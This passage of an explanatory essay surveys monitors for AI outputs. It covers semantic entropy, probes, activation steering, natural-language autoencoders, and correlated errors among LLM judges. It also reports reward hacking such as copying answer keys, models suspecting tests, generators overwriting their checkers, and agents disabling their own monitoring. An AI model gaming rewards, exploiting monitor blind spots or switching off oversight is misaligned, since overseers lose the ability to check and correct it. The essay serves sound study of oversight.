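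Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, so it still rated the wrong answer as more certain in about one pair in five. Entropy over exact wordings averaged 0.691. Asking the model to compare its answer with alternatives and estimate the probability that the answer was true scored 0.698.

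These models date from 2023, so the ranking of methods may have changed since. Asking the model directly worked better with larger models, so Farquhar and colleagues expected that method to become more competitive. Semantic entropy also takes more compute, because each question requires ten answers and many comparisons between them.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Measuring disagreement among those answers and the original claim detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

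Newer methods mostly try to improve the grouping. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let an answer belong partly to several groups, so the two BSkyB dates would not have to be either identical or unrelated. They also replace the usual entropy with Rényi entropy, which has a setting that controls how much rare answers count. At one setting it is:

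H₂ = −ln Σ pᵢ²

Li and Du apply Rényi entropy to a matrix that summarises the overlapping groups, but the effect can be shown with simple shares of the answers. If nine answers agree and one differs, the usual entropy is 0.33 and H₂ is 0.20. For the 5, 3 and 2 split, the usual entropy is 1.03 and H₂ is 0.97. H₂ therefore gives less weight to a single stray answer but stays high when the answers really disagree. Li and Du report that their method separates right from wrong answers better than earlier entropy methods on short factual questions, particularly with few samples or unreliable comparisons.

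### Consistent mistakes

If a model has learned a common misconception, it may repeat it in all ten answers. The semantic entropy is then 0, as it would be for ten correct answers, and better grouping cannot change that. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which excludes errors learned from bad training data and systematic failures of reasoning. Their test counted every wrong answer, so 0.790 understates how well the method detects confabulations in this narrow sense, but users need protection from all wrong answers.

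Consistent mistakes set a minimum miss rate. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time in 40 of every 100 errors, the monitor will accept those 40 unless it also rejects every correct answer that the model gives consistently. A low temperature raises this minimum because it makes the model repeat its most probable answer, whether or not it is right. The monitor can also reject correct answers when a question has many of them. Ten attempts to name a French river could produce ten different rivers, which would give the maximum entropy even though every answer is correct.

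### Probes

Instead of comparing several answers, a monitor can read the model's internal activity while it writes one. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called a *hidden state* or activation. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict something from this list. In its simplest form it computes:

score = σ(w · h + b)

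Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed h, so running the probe adds almost no computation.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model's answer was correct. These models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try another approach. The researchers split the reasoning at such words and used another language model to find the answer in each piece and check it against the known solution. The probes learned to predict these results from the reasoning model's hidden state at the end of each piece. In many cases the simple formula above did as well as a larger classifier.

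The study covered six open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.7 on new questions from the test they had trained on, and the best exceeded 0.9 on AIME, a mathematics competition, though on only 25 problems. The probes' confidence scores were mostly well calibrated, differing from the share of correct answers by an average of 10 percentage points or less.

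A probe may perform differently on other kinds of question. The table gives the AUROC of probes for one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. MATH contains competition problems, which are harder than GSM8K's school mathematics, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
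| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on school mathematics did little better than chance on logic puzzles. Farquhar and colleagues had found the same problem with a simple probe, which scored 0.687 in their main comparison and did worse when its training questions differed from the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, which helps when a developer cannot predict what users will ask.

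The probes could also partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. On MATH, their accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the reasoning and 79% at the end. This suggests that the probes detect how difficult a question is as well as errors in the reasoning. Difficulty helps in deciding whether to trust a model on a question, but not in choosing between two answers to the same question.

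Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model's reasoning early. As soon as an intermediate answer scored above a threshold, the system submitted it. Without early stopping, the 8-billion-parameter model got 88.6% of the MATH problems right. A threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and a threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer. A threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4%, while stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers saved a similar number of tokens but gave only about 82.5%.

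So the probe reduced the model's computation without improving its accuracy. When every intermediate answer scored low, the system still submitted the model's final answer. The researchers did not try withholding it or passing the question to a stronger model.

### Signals that the model does not use

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs of error by inserting a false step, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a reasoning model's working-out and letting the model continue. In one case the mistake carried through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning a correction.

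On school mathematics problems with planted errors, three versions of DeepSeek R1 gave the right final answer after reaching a wrong conclusion in 55 to 78% of cases, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected the error in 43% of cases and silently recovered in another 20%. The silent recoveries persisted on newly written problems that the models could not have memorised, and when the researchers hid the question so that the model could not simply solve it again.

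The models recovered far less often from their own mistakes than from planted ones. Phan and colleagues report recovery rates of at most 1.9%, but those are shares of all questions, most of which the models had reasoned through correctly. When a model's own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, it went on to give a right answer in 0% to about 11% of runs, depending on the model and test. The difference is still large, probably because a planted slip in simple arithmetic conflicts with what the model would have calculated, whereas its own mistake usually comes from a misreading or gap in understanding that is still there when it writes the final answer.

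To find the internal difference, the researchers compared hidden states from two kinds of run that both ended in correct answers. One contained a planted error that the model had silently overcome, and the other contained no error. The average difference between them is a list of numbers, v, which they call the *critique vector*. The tokens most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "However". They could then change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of this vector to its hidden states as it wrote:

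h′ = h + αv

On school mathematics problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B normally answered 77% of questions correctly. Setting α to 1 raised this to nearly 90%, and setting it to −1 lowered it to just over 50%. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because changing the pattern changed how often the model overcame errors, whereas a probe shows only that a pattern accompanies them. The vector also made the models better at finding mistakes in solutions they had not written, typically by four or five percentage points.

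On problems without planted errors, the gains were small and uneven. Accuracy on MATH changed by −0.2 to 1.4 points. The largest gain on school mathematics was Qwen3-4B's rise from 57.7% to 62.9%, but the same model answered 96% of these problems correctly elsewhere in the study. This difference suggests a problem with the test settings, perhaps a length limit or a failure to extract answers, so the improvement may have little to do with reasoning.

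If a model's activity contains evidence of a mistake and the model still gives the wrong answer, part of the fault lies in how the model uses that evidence. Egner and colleagues inferred something similar about hypnosis, where the brain registered conflict but did not respond with more control. A separate monitor could read the signal and then block the answer, ask for another attempt or escalate the question. This is probably the strongest case for a monitor that has no outside information about the answer, because it requires only that the generator fails to use information it already has.

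The evidence does not establish how often this happens. The experiments show that a classifier trained on known answers can extract a useful signal, but not that the model "knows" it is wrong. Some of that signal may reflect the difficulty of the question rather than an error, and if the model has learned something false, the resulting mistake may leave no signal. The classifier also depends on the model's own representations, so the two can fail together.

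### Translating internal activity into text

Probes can also detect particular kinds of misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studies cases where an AI agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting models, used simple artificial code examples to find a direction in the hidden states that accompanies this behaviour. Probes based on that direction caught cases that a language model reading the agent's written reasoning had missed.

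Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three sets of tasks. Its definition was broad and included cases where a model recalled a known solution after being told to solve the problem independently. The argument for probes depends more on cost than on these rates. Anthropic's investigation of some recent security incidents covered 481 million transcripts, and running a second language model over that many would be slow and expensive.

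A probe answers only the question that its developers trained it on. Anthropic has built a more open-ended tool that describes a hidden state in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h and writes a text z. Another, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the distance between the original and the reconstruction:

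loss = ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

A text that leaves out important information makes the hidden state h harder to recover. The finished tools recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the hidden states. In one test, automated investigators had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with one of these tools and in fewer than 3% without one.

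The texts also sometimes indicate that the model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, they indicated this 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote it. The rate in ordinary conversations was below 1%. Nobody can check these readings against the model's actual beliefs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making a test more realistic lowered the rate, as expected if the readings are right.

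This monitor confabulates too. For example, it might report that a passage about a historical dynasty names a particular king when it does not. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but never checks whether the text it produces is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. Semantic entropy also relies on repetition, and both methods can miss a mistake that is repeated.

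In May 2026, Anthropic considered the method too computationally demanding for large-scale monitoring during training, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each hidden state. By December, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports this change but says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

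Monitors that read internal signals are increasingly needed because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood effectiveness and limits.

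### Deciding when to answer

A confidence score serves as a monitor only when the system uses a threshold to decide how to act on it. The simplest action is to block answers that score below the threshold, which researchers call *abstention*. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered.

The best threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, answering with probability p of being right has an expected value of p − k(1 − p). This is positive when:

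p > k / (k + 1)

For k = 4, the system should answer when its chance of being right is above 80%. Suppose a well-calibrated monitor scores 1,000 answers, giving 0.95 to 400, 0.85 to 300, 0.5 to 200 and 0.2 to 100.

| Lowest score accepted | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Correct minus 4 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,000 | 755 | 245 | 75.5% | −225 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 735 | 165 | 81.7% | 75 |
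| 0.8 | 700 | 635 | 65 | 90.7% | 375 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 380 | 20 | 95.0% | 300 |

The strictest threshold gives the highest accuracy, but it discards 255 correct answers to avoid 45 wrong ones, which is too many when a wrong answer counts four times as much as a correct one.

The voting experiment by Gupta and colleagues gives two measured points on such a curve. Accuracy was 56.3% when the system answered every question after one attempt, and 82.9% when it made eight attempts and answered only the 35% of questions on which enough of them agreed. Per hundred questions, the second method gave about 27 fewer correct answers and 38 fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not if wrong answers are nearly harmless.

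The ranking of confidence scores can change with the rejection threshold, so accuracy at a single threshold can't show which score is best. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also averaged accuracy over many thresholds. Semantic entropy had the highest average, but for GPT-4's biographies it had the highest accuracy only until the system had rejected about 20% of the questions.

A threshold also has to suit the questions users ask. The probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH had an average calibration error of 3 percentage points on that test and 28 on AIME, where far fewer of the model's intermediate answers were correct. A threshold of 0.9 chosen on the easier problems could therefore let through many more mistakes on the harder ones, and developers would need new labelled examples to check.

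## Shared errors and other ways a monitor loses its independence

Adding a second monitor looks like an easy way to catch what the first one misses. If each monitor misses 10% of wrong proposals and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same proposal only 1% of the time. In practice, monitors tend to miss the same things. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are independent. Then:

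joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two monitors each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.25, both miss 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09, or 3.25%, of errors. That is more than three times the 1% that independence predicts. At a correlation of 0.5 the joint miss rate is 5.5%, and at 1 the second monitor catches nothing new. The joint rate can't exceed the lower of the two miss rates, so adding a second monitor that can reject proposals never lets more errors through. But it adds false alarms, because a correct proposal has to pass both monitors.

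### Programs written separately

Engineers relied on failures being independent long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and chooses an output by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately also fail independently.

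Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared every result with that of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

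Several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. With independent failures, two programs that each fail on one test in a thousand would fail together on about one in a million. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone, and the students named mostly the same parts as difficult. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

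### How alike language models' mistakes are

Language models have more in common than those students, since their developers use overlapping training data and similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face's leaderboard, averaged across pairs of models. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%, respectively.

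The measure counts only questions that both models get wrong, because two good models agree on many questions by being right, which would inflate the figure. Comparing their agreement with random choice probably overstates how unusual it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2 on HELM. The researchers adjusted both figures for accuracy, and the Hugging Face figure also for shared architecture and size. In a third test, where 20 models rated résumés, the effect of a shared company was not statistically significant. More accurate models had more similar errors in all three tests, even when they came from different companies.

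These shared errors matter most for a monitor that checks an answer by solving the problem itself, as language models often do. Suppose such a monitor would be wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If its errors were independent of the generator's and spread evenly over the wrong options, it would reach the same wrong answer, and so accept it, on about 7% of the questions the generator gets wrong. But if it is wrong on half of those questions, and picks the same wrong option as the generator in 60% of those cases, its miss rate is 30%.

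Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors grow more alike as models improve, using a measure that takes in all the questions. It compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions should agree on about 81% of them. If they actually agree on 87%, κ is 0.30, on a scale where 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones and 1 means they always agree. The measure controls for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

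Across 130 models and two benchmarks, similarity (κ) rose with accuracy. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, so the trend can't come from companies building new models out of their old ones. Question difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, because harder questions raised similarity only slightly. The trend may partly explain why monitors in Zhou and colleagues' experiments missed far more of a strong generator's errors than of a weak one's.

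### Panels of judges

With shared errors, a panel of monitors is worth less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

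effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, and adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

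Some items are hard for everyone, so even unrelated judges would share some errors. To allow for this, Kohli sorted the items by how much people had disagreed and simulated independent judges with the same error rates at each level. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, so difficulty measured this way explained little of the shortfall. Many items had no clear answer, and a judge that disagreed with the majority on those may not have been wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

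### Monitors that work differently

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a different kind of model would make different mistakes. A *decision model* takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The paper compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models on 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

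To look for shared errors, the researchers took the 84 rating-scale judgments on which Jev had been most confident and wrong, 12 from each of seven datasets. The language models gave the same wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). For the Decider's most confident errors, the share was 86.5%. The researchers estimated how often the ratings would match if the errors were independent, based on how often each language model gave that same rating to other texts with the same criterion and the same human rating. This estimate, which controls for a judge's tendency to rate everything too low, was only 50.3% for Jev's errors and 47.9% for the Decider's.

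Some of these "errors" are debatable. Several people had rated the texts behind 72 of Jev's confident errors, and the raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of them. The overlap still matters in practice because a cascade keeps Jev's confident verdicts. The cascades were more useful for saving money than for improving accuracy. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the three language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the threshold using the test data.

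In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared language models' written verdicts with those of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They paired 15 open models, gave both models in each pair the same claims and measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both accepted. The joint-miss formula splits this share into the part that independent errors would produce and the part that correlation adds.

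| Monitors | Expected if independent | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models' written verdicts | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Two probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The probes made fewer joint errors because each was more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated as those of the written verdicts (0.28 versus 0.25). Gorbett and colleagues had adjusted the models' thresholds so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. Without that adjustment, the models' tendency to answer "yes" would have raised false agreement to 30.2%. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled claims, while the models answered without any. The claims came from fixed datasets, and errors could be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

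Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, they share an error, because the two claims can't both be true. Checking for such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in written verdicts on three of the datasets. It can't detect cases where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those answers are consistent.

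### Judges that favour their own answers

Independence is weakest when a model judges its own work. The model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, so high marks alone don't prove bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures how far a judge's score for its own answers exceeds a reference judgment of their quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) compares the judge with an independent one and adjusts for differences in strictness. A judge may also accept its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. To separate this from favouritism, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures how much more often the judge prefers its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

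Judges may also give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text usually is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, the self-preference ratio (1 means no preference) was 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for medical conversations. For programming outputs that judges recognised as their own, the ratio was 1.88.

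The label on an answer can also create bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models judged selections in a task with no right answer, where writing style gave few clues about who had made each selection. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the author is therefore a simple precaution, but a judge may still recognise its own style in a longer text.

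Using a different model as the judge does not fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Shared mistakes are one likely cause. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge relying on its own answers will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and will reject a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

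### Training against the monitor

A monitor can also become less reliable because of how developers use it. If they use its score as the reward when training the generator, the generator becomes more likely to produce whatever the monitor accepts, including wrong answers. These wrong answers may be rare before training, so a test of the monitor done then may include very few of them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Collecting human judgments would have been too expensive, so a large reward model, which scores answers, stood in for people and supplied the "true" score. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences and played the part of the monitor. The researchers then pushed a generator towards answers that the monitor scored highly, either by choosing the best of n candidates or by reinforcement learning.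 The true score rose at first and later fell. They fitted these curves:

true score when choosing the best of n = d(α − βd)

true score in reinforcement learning = d(α − β ln d)

Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from what the generator originally produced. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. In best-of-n selection, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score peaks at about 150 candidates and has lost a third of its gain by 60,000.

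Larger monitors and monitors with more training data led to better true scores. A larger generator did not exploit the monitor more. The best-of-n result also means a system can over-optimise without any training, by searching through enough candidates for one the monitor scores highly. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar limit in their retrying experiments with programming tests.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with language models as monitors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using a monitor that rewarded it for each checklist item its answer satisfied. Three stronger models that played no part in the training judged the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of items newly credited by the monitor that all three stronger models rejected.

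With GPT-4o-mini as the monitor, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The monitor's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the generator improved for 200 training steps, then lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. With the stronger monitor GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected items stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow, and the benchmark score was still rising at the end.

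Both monitors wrongly gave credit to answers that met only part of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. A better monitor also could not make up for a poor checklist. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, judges who worked without the checklist preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's, because training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

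A monitor's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will work when a generator is trained against it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small mathematics verifier that did well on such a test, but the generator learned to exploit it during training, after which accuracy dropped and training collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports experiments with flaws deliberately planted in the verifier. When the verifier wrongly rewarded the word "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it gave that reward only half the time, the generator did not learn to exploit the flaw.

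How common exploits are at the start of training also matters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates the acceptance rate p from the share q of accepted outputs that exploit an error, so the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q). Training can raise p and still lower this product if q grows quickly enough. Acceptance rose while correctness fell when half of the accepted outputs were exploits at the start, but both rose throughout the experiment when the initial share was a tenth.

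### Control over the monitor

An agent must also lack permission to alter its monitor, since OpenAI has reported agents weakening their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). If an agent can change its monitor's code or switch off its alerts, the monitor's measured miss rate is no longer a good guide to how much it will miss. In an experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, the generator could overwrite the program that tested its work, and it learned to do so in two of eight runs with reinforcement learning alone.

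The remedy is ordinary access control. The monitor can run and store its settings and records under an account that the generator cannot change. The system should also refuse risky actions when the monitor does not respond, because otherwise disabling the monitor has the same effect as getting its approval.

### Which remedies work

Using a monitor from a different developer, the usual suggestion, helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, it rose slightly. Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, and the seven remaining judges were together worth 1.9 votes, less than the original nine were worth. Using a different developer's model is still a sensible way to avoid self-preference.

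The joint-miss formula shows why the gain is small. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.36. They then both miss 9.8% of errors. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but if the new monitor from outside the family misses 25% instead of 20%, the joint rate is 9.5% and most of the benefit is lost. Keeping the original correlation and improving both monitors to a miss rate of 15% would give a joint rate of 6.8%, lower than in either case.

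A different monitoring method helps only if it avoids the source of the shared mistakes. Decision models and probes work differently from a language model that writes out its verdict, yet their errors overlapped with those of other models about as much as before. Exact checkers are the clear exception. For example, a program that counts conflicting edges in a coloured graph has no learned misconceptions to share with the generator, although the person who wrote its specification may have made a mistake.

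Giving the monitor different information from the generator is the most promising remedy for shared gaps in knowledge, but the evidence is indirect. The correlation studies described here used the same questions or texts for all the models, so they could not test this remedy. In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, searching for a missing passage nearly doubled accuracy, and a second model with the same gap could hardly have provided that gain. Withholding information can also help, as Anthropic found when it hid its programming agent's explanations and earlier results from the monitor. Neither group measured whether the monitor's errors became less correlated with the generator's.

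The best-supported remedy for the problem of training against a monitor is to keep another monitor out of training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring outputs twice, once with the monitor used in training and once with a panel that the generator has never trained against. The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues showed when the weak monitor had stopped being useful, which was never apparent from that monitor's own rising scores. If an exact checker exists, it can work better than a panel. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains a small model against deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact program scores every output.

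When a held-out panel detects the problem, the developer still has to stop training or improve the monitor. The panel may also share blind spots with the training monitor, so some exploits can get past both. It stays independent only while its verdicts are kept out of the reward. If developers repeatedly adjust the training until the model passes the panel's checks, they are also optimising against the panel, though much more slowly.

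Gorbett and colleagues advise measuring accuracy and shared error for each pair of monitors on data like those the system will face, because false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair. This requires a large sample. If two monitors each miss 10% of wrong proposals, then among 100 wrong proposals both would miss the same one on average if their errors were independent, and about three if their errors had a correlation of 0.25. A difference that small could easily be chance. Among 1,000 wrong proposals, the figures would be about 10 and 33, and the difference would be easier to detect.
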